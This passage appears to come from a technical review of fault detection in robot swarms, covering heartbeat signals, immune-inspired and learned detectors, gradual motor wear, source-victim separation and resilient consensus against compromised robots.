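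If the robots act one at a time in a fixed order, two colours are not enough, because a robot still waiting for its turn looks the same as a crashed one. Clemente and Feletti solve this by having each robot cycle through three colours, numbered 0, 1 and 2. A robot about to switch from 1 to 2 may see neighbours already showing 2, but a neighbour still showing 0 must have missed a turn. With *n* robots, detection takes between 1 and 2*n* − 1 rounds from the first missed turn, so up to 39 rounds in a swarm of 20. The longest delay occurs only if all the robots but one crash.

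Clemente and Feletti prove that no method of this kind is reliable when robots act at irregular times with no upper limit on the wait between actions. A heartbeat signal therefore needs a deadline, because without one a missing signal may only be late.

They also prove that the group cannot reliably keep track of *which* robots have crashed, even when they all act together. If all the robots are on one spot, only their colours distinguish them. Suppose there are *k* colours and robots crash one after another, each showing a different colour. The working robots eventually have to use a colour that a crashed robot already shows, and nothing then distinguishes them from that robot. Such a swarm could alert the supervisor that at least one robot had failed, but could not identify which one to collect. The proof depends on the robots being anonymous, so a real swarm can avoid the problem if each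 robot includes its serial number in its signals.

Stopping the whole swarm after one robot crashes makes sense for firefighters if the task needs every robot. In most of the swarms described so far, stopping them all would do far more harm than the crashed robot.

### Turning behaviour into six yes-or-no answers

When a faulty robot still signals, its neighbours have to assess its behaviour to detect the fault. Tarapore and colleagues developed the most thoroughly tested method of this kind in 2017, for simulated e-pucks. Each robot has a sensor that measures the distance and direction of other robots up to a metre away. The robot can use these measurements to calculate how far apart two of its neighbours are and how far each has travelled.

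The observer reduces each neighbour's behaviour to six yes-or-no features, written as a string of ones and zeros called a feature vector. Two features describe the neighbour's surroundings, two its movement and two how it reacts to others. The right-hand columns below give an invented example in which ten robots travel close together and one of them has two dead motors.

| Feature is 1 if the robot... | Nine healthy robots | Robot with dead motors |
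|---|---|---|
| had a neighbour within 15 cm for most of the last 10 s | 1 | 1 |
| had a neighbour 15–30 cm away for most of the last 10 s | 1 | 1 |
| covered over 15% of the distance possible at full speed | 1 | 0 |
| turned while moving in over 5% of observations | 1 | 0 |
| did so with a neighbour within 30 cm | 1 | 0 |
| did so with no neighbour within 30 cm | 0 | 0 |

A single robot often sees a neighbour only briefly and through noisy sensors, so the robots exchange their feature vectors and each takes the majority value for every feature.

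The method relies partly on data from the robot under observation, which transmits its own rate of turning while observers measure how far it moves. The observers multiply the two, so a robot whose wheels spin in place doesn't count as turning while it moves. A robot that sent a false turning rate could still alter three of its six features. A completely dead robot would also stop sending the signals that others use to locate it, so this method can only supplement a heartbeat.

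### How the robots decide what is normal

Each robot counts how many robots it sees with each feature vector and enters the counts into the crossregulation model from immunology, without being told what normal behaviour looks like. In this model, the immune system attacks germs and leaves the body's own cells alone because the body's own material is common and germs are rare.

The model has two kinds of cell: effector cells, which drive an attack, and regulatory cells, which restrain it. Both multiply by binding to cells that present a feature vector, and each robot with that vector adds more presenting cells. An effector cell multiplies if no regulatory cell has bound to the same presenting cell, whereas a regulatory cell multiplies only if an effector cell has. When few robots share a vector, the effector cells always end up outnumbering the regulatory cells. When many robots share it,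 the regulatory cells can end up outnumbering the effector cells if there are enough of them at the start. Tarapore and colleagues chose the starting numbers to ensure this.

For each vector, the robot then adds up the two populations:

*E* = sum of *θᵢEᵢ*, and *R* = sum of *θᵢRᵢ*.

Here *Eᵢ* and *Rᵢ* are the numbers of effector and regulatory cells specialised in vector *i*. The weight *θᵢ* is 1 if vector *i* exactly matches the vector under test, and falls exponentially with the number of features that differ. The robot classes the tested vector as normal if *R* exceeds *E*, and as abnormal if *E* exceeds *R*. Because of the weights, the robot may still class a rare vector as normal if it closely resembles a common one.

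The robot repeats this ten times a second for nine seconds and takes the majority result. The robots vote in the tenth second. Once a robot has received more than five votes on a neighbour's behaviour, it records the majority verdict and passes it on through the swarm. All the robots then clear their lists and start again. A robot that has wandered off may get no verdict, because too few others can observe it. Tarapore and colleagues suggest that isolated robots rely on self-detection.

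Lengthening this period reduces false alarms but delays detection. Tarapore and colleagues recommend a long period where dealing with a suspected fault is expensive, and a short one where a faulty robot could be catastrophic.

### Ten robots with one fault, and ten with eight

Millard summarises the settings of an earlier version of the method, from 2015, as a simple rule. An observer classes a behaviour as normal if at least two neighbours show it, or if it differs from such a behaviour in fewer than a third of its features, which means at most one feature out of six.

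In the table, nine robots have the vector 111110 and the one with dead motors has 110000. Each healthy robot detects eight others with the same vector as its own and classes their behaviour as normal. It detects only one robot with 110000, which differs from the common vector in three places, so it classes that robot as abnormal. All nine healthy robots vote the same way, and the swarm correctly identifies the faulty robot.

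Now suppose that a faulty software update disables the motors of eight robots, which then all have the vector 110000. Of the two healthy robots, one is still moving among them, with the vector 111110, and the other has driven clear of the group and is turning alone, with 001101. Each faulty robot sees seven others standing still, so it classes standing still as normal. It also sees the two moving robots, whose vectors differ from the common one in three and five places and from each other in four, so by the same rule it classes both as abnormal. The supervisor would receive two alerts, both about working robots, and none about the eight faulty ones.

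If the two healthy robots moved alike, their vectors would match, each faulty robot would see the same behaviour twice, and the swarm would report nothing. The rule can also fail when far fewer than half the robots are faulty. With two immobile robots out of ten, each healthy observer sees two neighbours with the vector 110000 and accepts it. The 2017 version has different settings, so its limit may differ, but its tests had only one faulty robot at a time.

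Other comparisons between robots have the same weakness. Millard describes a method by Lau and colleagues in which each foraging robot compares the objects it has collected, the energy it has used and the distance it has travelled with its neighbours' figures. The method allows for changes in the surroundings, because if food runs out, every robot collects less and none stands out. But if most of a faulty robot's neighbours are also faulty, its results match theirs and it classes itself as working properly.

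In Millard's own proposal, each robot carries a small simulator and a copy of the program that its neighbours run. The robot simulates its neighbours several times from their current positions, then checks whether they end up roughly where the simulations predicted. Because this check doesn't rely on the majority, eight robots with dead motors would all fail it. However, the robot needs an accurate copy of the others' program and a good enough model of the ground, which are hard to provide if the robots learn as they work or enter unknown terrain.

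### What the simulated swarms detected

Tarapore and colleagues tested their 2017 method on 20 simulated e-pucks in an arena three metres square. The robots gathered, spread out, flocked, moved towards a beacon or foraged. One robot had one of seven faults: its left motor, right motor or both stopped; its front obstacle sensors always reported nothing, always reported an obstacle, or gave random readings; or its measurements of other robots' positions were wrong. The researchers ran each of the 35 combinations of behaviour and fault 20 times, for ten minutes each time.

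The tests measured the share of the time during which the swarm correctly identified the faulty robot. In the four simpler tasks, this averaged 89% for the three motor faults and for obstacle sensors that gave random readings or always reported an obstacle. A heartbeat misses all of these faults. The average was 55% for obstacle sensors that reported nothing and 32% for wrong position measurements. In foraging, it was only 1% for wrong position measurements but 84% across the other six faults.

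The missed faults left the robots' behaviour looking normal. Robots that are spreading out don't use the position sensor, so damage to it has no effect that a neighbour could see. In a flock, a robot that cannot sense obstacles still stays with the group, because the others move out of its way. For a supervisor, these misses may do no harm as long as the task stays the same. The foraging result is more worrying, because robots need the position sensor to follow signals to food. A robot that cannot follow them looks the same as one that is still searching, and it could go on searching for the whole mission.

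When all 20 robots were healthy, the swarm classed them as normal 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. This error rate is low for a detector but can still mean many alerts for a person. The largest errors came in two flocking runs, in which up to five robots wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they found the flock. The swarm classed these robots as abnormal, and they were behaving differently, but they had no fault.

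A detector that learned normal behaviour only once would probably fail when the swarm changed task. Here, the false-alarm rate stayed at or below about 1% when the robots switched between behaviours, whether all at once or one by one. When the researchers removed the food from the foraging arena, the rate rose to 3% during the 140 seconds in which the robots adapted.

In the supplementary experiments, with all the robots' detection cycles in step, the swarm found the faulty robot in about 90% of runs, after 51 seconds on average. When the researchers shifted the robots' clocks by random amounts averaging five seconds, detection fell to about 80% of runs and took 127 seconds. Even two minutes is short compared with the nine minutes or so by which one immobile e-puck delayed Bjerknes and Winfield's group, so a swarm that responded to the detection could avoid much of that delay.

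The European Union funded this work through the GIFTED-MRS project. CORDIS's *Novel fault-detection technology for environmental monitoring by robot teams*, a summary from the EU's research information service, reports that overall, the system detected faults within three minutes in more than 90% of the tested conditions, with under 2% false alarms. The 90% figure isn't comparable with the 32% average for one of the faults, because a swarm may identify a faulty robot after two minutes and then class it as normal again for most of the run. If the display simply showed each new classification, the alert would keep appearing and disappearing.

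### Seven physical robots

Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019), in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, tested the method on hardware, using seven mobile robots. The robots carried out three standard swarm tasks, and the researchers introduced several types of sensor and actuator fault. The robots reliably detected faults in one another, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during a run.

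The trial with seven real robots is important evidence because the method depends on robots measuring each other's movements, and the simulations with 20 robots may have understated sensor noise. It also shows that small robots can run the immune model and exchange votes while they work. It is weaker evidence about large swarms, because seven robots can probably observe each other most of the time, whereas a faulty robot in a swarm spread over a field may have only one or two neighbours in range. The trial also does not remove the difficulty with shared faults, which should be worse in a small group because four robots with the same defect are already a majority of seven.

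### Detectors that learn from earlier runs

A detector can learn from data that engineers record beforehand, instead of treating the current majority as normal. The data may contain only normal runs, or both normal and faulty runs with labels.

Harrou, Sun and colleagues at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, use a method that needs data only from normal runs. They record the robots' relative positions and apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds which measurements usually rise and fall together. In a formation, for example, a robot that moves away from the neighbour on its left normally gets closer to the one on its right. A robot that breaks such a pattern causes a deviation that these relationships don't explain. The researchers track the deviations over time with two control charts, a tool from factory quality control that raises an alarm when a value crosses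 a limit set from normal data. Some control charts add up small deviations, so they suit slow wear as well as sudden failures.

KAUST's *One bad apple can spoil a robot swarm* tested the method on simulated foot-bots, a type of wheeled robot, with four faults: an abrupt change, a gradual drift, a random walk and a complete stop. The method detected all four significantly better than existing approaches. It needs no mathematical model of the swarm and no data sent by the robots themselves, which helps when a fault has damaged a robot's radio. But a supervisor cannot work out from this comparison how many false alarms to expect. The normal runs also have to resemble the later mission, because healthy robots may cross the limits too if the ground or the task changes.

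Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, also used runs with faulty robots. They kept Tarapore and colleagues' simulated arena, four simpler tasks, seven faults and voting, but replaced the immune model with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases. For each task, they trained a classifier on what healthy robots observed in simulated swarms where the faulty robots were known. During a test, each robot collects ten observations of a neighbour over one second, and the classifier estimates the probability that the neighbour is faulty. The robot counts the neighbour as faulty if that probability is above 0.5.

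The classifiers were tested with the six yes-or-no features and also with five plain measurements: the speeds of the two wheels, the distance to the nearest neighbour, the average distance to all neighbours and the distance travelled. They did better than the immune model in 20 of the 28 combinations of task and fault with the measurements, and in 17 with the yes-or-no features. The advantage of the measurements is clearest when robots gather and one of them cannot sense obstacles. That robot bumps into its neighbours, while the healthy ones keep a small gap. The feature "neighbour within 15 cm" is 1 in both cases, but the measured distance differs. No classifier could find a broken position sensor in robots that were spreading out, because the fault does not change their behaviour.

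Carminati and colleagues report their results as an F-score, which combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of faulty robots that the swarm detects. They chose a version that gives more weight to recall:

*F* = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

The score penalizes missed faults more than false alarms. A detector that finds every faulty robot but is wrong in half its detections scores 0.83, while one that raises no false alarms but finds only half the faulty robots scores 0.56. This weighting suits a swarm whose robots can easily double-check a suspect, but a supervisor who has to investigate every alert might well prefer the second detector.

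The classifiers' main advantage should be in swarms with many faulty robots, because they have learned what a fault looks like and don't need a healthy majority for comparison. Carminati and colleagues varied each robot's chance of being faulty from 10% to 90% and found almost no effect on the average score. This is encouraging, but a high F-score is easier to achieve when faults are more common. A detector that reports every robot as faulty scores 0.98 when 90% of them are, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, but only 0.36 when 10% are. The steady scores with up to about half the robots faulty are therefore better evidence of this advantage than those at 90%.

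### Faults that nobody thought to inject

All these detection rates are for faults that the researchers chose. In simulations, Carminati and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on the same seven faults. Millard argues that robots can fail in so many ways, alone and in combination, that nobody can collect examples of all of them. A classifier trained to separate normal runs from certain faults may class an unfamiliar fault as normal. Millard makes this criticism of earlier detectors by Christensen and colleagues, which were neural networks trained on data from real s-bots with deliberately disabled tracks. The networks detected the faults within seconds, but not while a robot was waiting, because a stopped track makes no difference to a robot that isn't trying to move.

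Detectors that look for anything unusual can in principle find an unforeseen fault, but the simulations support this only for the seven faults on the list, which are not a sample of the faults that occur in the field. Some faults may be far more common than others, so a high score on five of the seven does not mean that a swarm will detect five-sevenths of its real faults.

Simulated faults are also simpler than real ones. In Carminati and colleagues' tests, a broken position sensor made the robot move wrongly but didn't affect its observations of others, its messages or its votes, although all of them use the same circuit board. A real defect in that board could also make the robot's reports about others unreliable. The simulated faults are also permanent, whereas a loose connector may fail for two seconds, recover, and fail again an hour later. A detector that takes a majority over nine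 seconds would probably miss such brief failures.

When a fault begins may also matter. In Tarapore and colleagues' 2017 simulations, the fault appears to have been present from the start. By their published formulas, the three features about turning count every observation since the run began. Suppose a robot turns in 20% of observations for ten minutes and then loses both motors. If its neighbours observe it continuously, the share of observations in which it turned doesn't drop below 5% for another 30 minutes. The feature for distance travelled would change within ten seconds, but until the other features followed, the robot's vector would differ from a healthy robot's in one feature instead of three, and the detector might not flag it.

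Researchers could test some of this without new hardware. They could train a classifier on six of the seven faults and measure how often it detects the seventh, start faults at random times, and let a damaged sensor corrupt the robot's votes as well as its steering. Carminati and colleagues call for further tests before anyone uses their method in the field, because their tasks were simpler than most real ones and results from simulation may not carry over to real robots.

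## Tests of detection of gradual wear and of the robot that causes the trouble

In most tests of fault detection, faults begin at full strength, as when a motor suddenly stops working, but real robots often fail slowly. O'Keeffe cites Carlson and Murphy's field study, in which dust and debris on motors and sensors were among the most common causes of failure.

Slow wear makes a robot faulty gradually, so engineers have to decide how much wear counts as a fault. Comparing a robot with its neighbours also becomes less reliable, because all the robots are wearing out at different rates. The longer worn robots stay at work, the harder it is to find the next worn robot.

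The early signs are small. In O'Keeffe's simulations, each motor has a condition *d*, from 1 (perfect) to 0 (worn out), and turns its wheel at this share of the maximum speed:

speed = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(2*d* − 1))).

A new motor reaches 99%, a motor at 0.75 reaches 92%, and a motor at 0.3 reaches 12%. Random variation of about 5% nearly hides the difference between a new motor and one at 0.75. Power use changes earlier, rising from 75% to 97% of the motor's maximum between 1 and 0.75, because the motor has to work harder to keep up its speed.

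To find out when a robot should stop for maintenance, O'Keeffe simulated ten robots that collected objects and returned to base whenever the condition of any part fell below a set limit. They collected the most objects when the limit was between 0.7 and 0.8. Higher limits interrupted the work too often, and with a limit of 0.3 or less, some robots could no longer get back to base. O'Keeffe therefore aimed to detect wear at 0.75.

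### Fixed limits in a tunnel

The simplest detector compares each robot's readings with a fixed limit. O'Keeffe and Millard (2023), in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, simulated five robots that dig a tunnel 0.8 metres wide and carry the soil back to the entrance. Dust gradually wears their wheels, their digging tools and the ultrasonic sensors they use to locate one another. Each robot keeps separate records of its power use for digging, driving with a load and driving without one. When the median of the last 50 readings in a record exceeds its limit, the robot returns for maintenance.

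In ten 15-minute runs without this detector, nine of the 50 robots ran out of power in the field. With the detector, none did, and the swarm dug nearly as much as a swarm without wear. But it used almost twice as much power as a swarm without wear, partly because robots with slightly worn motors keep working and draw more power.

This trial compared early maintenance only with no maintenance, which is a weak baseline. Maintenance also took only five seconds and a full recharge ten, so a robot that returned early lost little working time. The detector was worst at finding wear in the digging tools, because robots spent little of their time digging and wear built up between readings. O'Keeffe and Millard suggest routine checks of parts that robots seldom use. A fixed limit also requires engineers to know beforehand how much power each activity takes, and a healthy robot on soft ground could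 exceed the limit.

### The antibody population model

O'Keeffe's artificial antibody population model compares robots with one another and needs no fixed limit on power. It draws on a theory that antibodies recognise each other as well as germs, and that this mutual recognition stops them from attacking the body.

In the model, an antibody is a five-second recording of a robot's speed, rate of turning and power use, with six readings a second. Each robot stores recordings of its own behaviour and adds a new one only if it differs enough from those already stored. Each recording has a number called its population, which starts at zero.

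Every 50 seconds, the robot compares each recording with its own last 50 seconds of behaviour and with the same data from its neighbours. Each comparison gives a similarity score, from 0 for a poor match to 4 for a perfect one. With O'Keeffe's settings for motors in a swarm of ten, the population then changes by

own × (1 + 0.24 × library) − 0.3 × neighbours − 1.2.

Here "own" is the similarity to the robot's own recent behaviour, and "neighbours" is the sum of the similarities to the nine other robots. "Library" is the similarity to the closest match in a shared collection of recordings from earlier faults, with a maximum of 1.5. A population grows if the robot often behaves this way and the others don't. The robot deletes a recording whose population falls below zero, and detects a fault when a population rises above 1.

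Suppose a healthy robot's recording scores 3 against its own behaviour and 2.5 against each of nine neighbours. The recording's population changes by 3 − 6.75 − 1.2 = −4.95, and the robot deletes the recording. A worn robot moves differently, so its recording might score only 0.5 against each neighbour. The population then grows by 0.45 per update and passes 1 at the third update, after 150 seconds. If the library holds a similar fault with a score of 1, the population grows by 1.17 and the robot detects the fault at the first update. But if four of the neighbours are equally worn and the recording scores 2.5 against each of them, the population shrinks by 1.95, and the model misses all five worn robots.

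The robots keep separate recordings for the signals they use to locate one another. A robot can't measure how far its own signal carries, so it records the distance to the nearest neighbour that it can sense but that can't sense it. Because the recordings are separate, every correct detection also shows whether a motor or the signal is at fault.

To diagnose which motor is worn, someone first labels the recordings in the library with what maintenance found. The software then gives each new fault the label of the recording it most resembles. In tests, 79% of these diagnoses were right, 12% were wrong and 9% were for healthy robots. Excluding the healthy robots, 87% were right. However, always diagnosing wear in both motors would have been right for 75% of all detections.

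### How early the model finds wear

O'Keeffe first tested the model on ten robots, one of which wore out while the condition of the other nine stayed constant. The table gives the range of medians over three versions of this test, which differed in how worn the other nine were. O'Keeffe built the first library from faults that the model had found without a library, and the second from faults that it had found using the first library.

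| | No library | First library | Second library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor: share of faulty time detected | 64–78% | 79–86% | 82–86% |
| Motor: condition at detection | 0.40–0.53 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.57–0.60 |
| Signal: share of faulty time detected | 79–85% | 84–86% | 93–100% |
| Signal: condition at detection | 0.53–0.61 | 0.55–0.63 | 0.64–0.74 |

The model detected motor wear well after the target of 0.75. By the speed formula, a wheel at 0.60 has already dropped to 73% of its maximum speed, and a wheel at 0.40 to 27%. O'Keeffe could not detect motor wear earlier without many false alarms, and suspects that power use has too little weight in the model.

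The delay matters because a robot has to get back to base before its motors wear out. In these simulations, the fastest-wearing motors lose 0.0015 of their condition per second on average. If both of a robot's motors wear at this rate, then by the speed formula it can travel about 19 more metres from a condition of 0.60, but only 4.5 metres from 0.40. The journey from the objects back to base is at least five metres.

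The model classed healthy robots as faulty for a median of 0% of the time, but it still raised brief false alarms. In some tests with the second library for signals, it made at least as many false detections as correct ones, though the false ones tended to disappear sooner.

The model needed at least five robots to work reliably. It still worked with up to five of ten robots wearing out together, probably because they wore at different rates and so behaved differently. Once six or more were wearing out, false alarms increased because the healthy robots were then the unusual ones. In another test, O'Keeffe suddenly cut the condition of between one and ten robots by a third, as rough ground might. When this affected most of the swarm, the model usually classed the slower movement as normal. That avoids many alerts when the ground changes, but the supervisor would also get no alert if the ground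 were slowly ruining every robot.

O'Keeffe then let all the robots wear out while they collected objects, in swarms of 10 and 20. When the model was used to decide when each robot should return, the robots collected 70% to 97% as many objects as with the best fixed limit on condition, which requires perfect knowledge of every part. When the robots had a positioning system, the model prevented any from running out of power away from base. It did worse when the robots had to find their way by staying within range of one another, because they often had to wait for a connection, and a motor that isn't running shows no sign of wear. O'Keeffe's simulation also lets idle motors wear as fast as running ones, which is harsher than reality.

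### Withdrawing a robot or switching it off

Some fault-tolerance methods switch a faulty robot off once they detect it. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) compared this with withdrawing robots early for maintenance, using simulated swarms of up to 20 robots in an open arena and in one with corridors. Swarms did better with early withdrawal in many scenarios. Switched-off robots blocked corridors and formed clusters of obstacles in the open arena.

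A single stopped robot can block a corridor that is wide enough for others to pass. In O'Keeffe's earlier simulations, the corridors were two metres wide and the robots turned away from anything within half a metre. A robot that stops in the middle leaves a gap of about 90 cm on each side. Another robot, well under 30 cm wide, would fit through the gap, but it would always be within half a metre of the wall or the stopped robot, so its avoidance rule may keep turning it back.

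Switching a robot off therefore makes it safe to ignore only if its signals were the problem. Doing so should free a group anchored to a robot with broken motors, but it leaves the robot's body in place. It can also make matters worse in the version of the task without a positioning system, where robots relay position signals and a robot stops moving if it loses its chain of neighbours back to the base. Switching off one robot in that chain can strand every robot beyond it.

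In a narrow space, someone or something has to move the faulty robot. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (2025) describes digging robots that do this themselves. When one robot bumps into another, it estimates whether the other is faulty and stationary. If so, the group gradually pushes that robot aside. If robots can do this reliably, the supervisor may only need to know about a blocked passage when the pushing fails.

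### The faulty robot and its victims

A healthy robot queuing behind a broken one in a corridor performs as badly as the broken one. Similarly, in Bjerknes and Winfield's trials, up to three healthy e-pucks stayed behind with two broken ones. A detector that checked only whether robots had fallen behind would have reported all of them. Cui (2026), in *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection*, calls this source-victim ambiguity, where the faulty robot is the source and the healthy robots it impairs are its victims.

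In Cui's proposed solution, each robot keeps two numbers that stand for stress. Its own stress rises as its performance falls. Its absorbed stress comes from signals that its six nearest neighbours send out, which are stronger the more stress those neighbours have. The robot then calculates

ratio = own stress / (own stress + absorbed stress).

The ratio should be near 1 for a source and near 0 for a victim. A robot isolates itself if its total stress exceeds a limit, which is 0.30 for a ratio above 0.6, 0.35 for a ratio between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.45 for a lower ratio. It returns to work once its total stress has stayed below 0.25 for three time steps (0.3 seconds).

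The table applies these rules to an invented case in which one robot breaks down and obstructs three others.

| Robot | Own stress | Absorbed stress | Ratio | Total | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken robot | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Isolates itself |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Isolates itself for now |
| Second neighbour | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Keeps working |
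| Third neighbour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Keeps working |

With a single limit of 0.35 for every robot, the second neighbour would also have isolated itself. If the broken robot stops affecting the others, the nearest neighbour's stress fades and that robot can return to work after about a second. The broken robot's stress stays high, so it remains isolated, and a supervisor would need only one lasting alert.

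The outcome changes if the four robots are in a corridor, because the broken robot still blocks the way after it isolates itself. The other three continue to perform badly. Their absorbed stress fades while their own stress keeps rising. By Cui's formula, the own stress of a robot performing 20% below normal settles at about 0.65, and its ratio approaches 1. All three healthy robots then look like sources. This problem could not arise in Cui's simulated arena, which has no obstacles.

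### Tests of the stress ratio

Cui simulated swarms of 30 to 120 robots in which a faulty robot first loses performance and then, usually about a second later, starts to impair nearby robots. In a swarm of 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, Cui compared the ratio with two simpler rules. In one, each robot isolates itself when its performance drops below 80%. In the other, neighbours vote on robots that seem to perform badly.

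| Method | Average performance of the swarm | Share of isolated robots that were faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stress ratio | 72% | 90% |
| Self-check | 21% | 32% |
| Neighbours' vote | 2% | 28% |
| No detection | 13% | – |

The vote did more harm than no detection because it isolated so many victims. The ratio kept the swarm close to 75%, which is roughly the most that three-quarters of the robots can contribute. In a separate test with 30% of the robots faulty, using a single limit wrongly isolated 16% of the healthy robots, compared with 6% when using the three limits.

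These differences are large, but the two simpler rules were easy to beat because they use only a robot's current performance, which is low both for robots that cause the trouble and for robots affected by it. The vote was also much simpler than Tarapore and colleagues' immune model, so its failure doesn't show that their method would fail in the same way.

Cui's method also depends heavily on timing. A robot's "own" stress measures its loss of performance, whatever the cause, so it rises in victims as well as in the robot causing the trouble. The ratio distinguishes them mainly because the source deteriorates first. When Cui removed the delay, so that a faulty robot impaired its neighbours from the start, the share of isolated robots that were faulty fell from 95% to 57%. Poor communication affected the method less. Losing half of all messages had little effect, but when no messages got through,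 the number of healthy robots isolated per run rose from about four to 18.

Slow wear could be a harder test. With the paper's constants, a robot that runs steadily at 3% below normal has an own stress of 0.32, which exceeds the limit of 0.30, so it isolates itself as a source. A robot at 10% below normal has an own stress of only 0.24 and does not isolate itself. In O'Keeffe's simulations, a motor that is still fit for work may be 7% slower than a new one. Cui's simulations had no sensor noise, and each robot had an exact measure of its own performance. A real robot searching for objects may be unable to distinguish poor performance from bad luck. Cui chose the settings by hand and names hardware trials with 10 to 20 robots as a next step.

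### Waiting, recalling or abandoning

Once the software has found the robot that causes the trouble, a diagnosis can help the supervisor decide what to do with it. O'Keeffe and colleagues had a neighbour drive up to the suspect robot and put it through a series of tests, in this order:

| Instruction | Response | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No reply, keeps moving | Program has hung |
| Stop | No reply, stands still | No power |
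| Sense the neighbour | Senses nothing | Sensors have failed |
| Spin on each wheel | Doesn't turn | A motor has failed |
| Drive straight ahead | Drives in a curve | A motor runs at half speed |
| Turn a full circle while sensing the neighbour | Loses the neighbour for part of the turn | Sensors detect only what is ahead |

A robot that has driven into a wall because its sensors failed will fail the sensor test before anyone suspects its motors. If a robot passes every test, the alarm is treated as false and the robot goes back to work.

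After a successful repair, the robots store and share the pattern of behaviour that the fault produced. When a similar pattern appears, they try the same repair without running the tests. In simulated swarms of 10 to 160 robots, they diagnosed 68% to 76% of faults from memory and misclassified 3% to 5%. The system assumes reliable communication and one fault per robot at a time.

Waiting makes sense if the robot may recover where it is and the others don't need it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports such a case from a fleet of 96 robots, which was not a swarm. One robot lost the link to a motion sensor at 11:24 and was back at work at 11:37, after an 11-minute restart on the spot, while the rest of the fleet carried on. A supervisor can also wait if the fault does no harm. In O'Keeffe and colleagues' simulations of a swarm moving towards a beacon, robots that could sense only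 what was ahead sometimes made the whole group faster, because they kept going instead of turning back towards the others.

A robot that recovers may still have the fault. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) argues that existing detection methods for swarms are probably too slow for faults that come and go. A log of short failures would still let the supervisor recall a robot after its third or fourth failure.

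The supervisor should recall a robot with a worn motor early, because the longer the supervisor waits, the less far the robot can travel. To make this decision, the supervisor needs to know whether a motor or a sensor is at fault, but only the person who repairs the robot needs to know which of the two motors is worn. The robot also needs a way to find the base. In O'Keeffe's simulations without a positioning system, some robots correctly detected their own wear but couldn't return because the chain of neighbours had broken. The supervisor would have had to restore the chain before recalling them.

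O'Keeffe and colleagues' system shuts down and abandons a robot if the fault persists after all the tests. The median number of robots abandoned per simulated hour was zero in swarms of up to 90 and one in a swarm of 160. But the simulated robots could replace one another's motors and sensors, which no existing swarm robots can do. In a real swarm, a robot with a dead motor stays where it is until someone fetches it, which is more urgent if it blocks a passage.

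The tests also cannot tell a broken robot from one that is stuck. A healthy robot with its wheels stuck in mud would fail the spin test, and the swarm would diagnose a dead motor. A supervisor who sees only "motor failure" may abandon the robot, but could try backing it out first if the alert also showed its camera image and its position on a map.

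## Theory and trials of swarms with compromised robots

An attacker who controls a robot can choose its errors so that they all push the swarm the same way, whereas a broken sensor's errors are unrelated to the swarm's goal. The compromised robot may still move and signal like a healthy one. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes false messages as harder to detect and more severe than complete failures.

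Errors in one direction do more damage than random errors because swarms often average their robots' estimates. Suppose 100 robots estimate the same share, and each is off by about 10 percentage points at random. Most of the errors cancel, so the average is off by only about one point, and by less in a larger swarm. If a quarter of the robots report 10 points too little, the average is 2.5 points too low, however large the swarm is. Chin and Pinciroli's swarms coped with a poor sensor in every robot, but those robots reported honestly.

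Some faults also cause one-sided errors, such as a sensor that always reads zero. Most defences therefore try to limit the harm from false information without determining whether the robot sending it is broken or hostile.

### One robot that never changes its value

Many swarms reach agreement by repeated averaging. Each robot sends its neighbours a value, such as a heading or a meeting point, then replaces it with the average of its own value and theirs. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, point out that a single robot can bring such a group to any value by never changing its own value.

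Suppose five robots, all in contact with one another, have to agree on a meeting point along a road. Four of them start with 18, 19, 21 and 22 metres, an average of 20. The fifth always sends 70. After one round, the four healthy robots all have the value 30, which is already outside the range they started with. From then on, each of them calculates

new value = (4 × old value + 70) / 5.

The healthy robots' values move a fifth of the remaining distance to 70 in every round. They reach 38 after two rounds, 64.6 after ten and 69.4 after 20. With fewer links between robots this takes longer, but the values still end up at 70 as long as the fifth robot's value reaches all the healthy robots, directly or through others.

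This resembles anchoring, except that the e-pucks' drift towards the beacon could eventually free them from a broken robot. Here, the robots have overwritten their original values, so nothing draws them back to 20. They also agree with one another almost perfectly, so a supervisor watching for disagreement would see nothing wrong.

### Discarding extreme values

LeBlanc and colleagues' remedy is a rule called W-MSR (weighted mean subsequence reduced). The designer first chooses *F*, the number of bad robots the swarm should withstand. In each round, a robot discards the *F* highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own. The table shows the first round for the four healthy robots with *F* = 1.

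| Own value | Discards | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 70 | 18, 19, 21, 22 | 20.0 |
| 19 | 18 and 70 | 19, 21, 22 | 20.7 |
| 21 | 18 and 70 | 19, 21, 22 | 20.7 |
| 22 | 18 and 70 | 19, 21, 22 | 20.7 |

The robots discard the 70 in every later round and settle on 20.7, which is slightly above their true average because three of them also discarded an honest 18.

According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), a main advantage of W-MSR is that no robot has to identify the misbehaving ones. This is also a drawback for a supervisor, because a robot discards honest values in the same way as false ones, so W-MSR produces no detections to base an alert on.

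If the network has enough links, the rule guarantees that the healthy robots agree on a value within the range of their starting values. A stubborn robot can still determine which value in that range they agree on. This does little harm if the robots are measuring a temperature and all the healthy readings lie between 18 and 22 degrees, but it matters more if they are choosing a meeting point and their proposals are a kilometre apart.

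### How many links the rule needs

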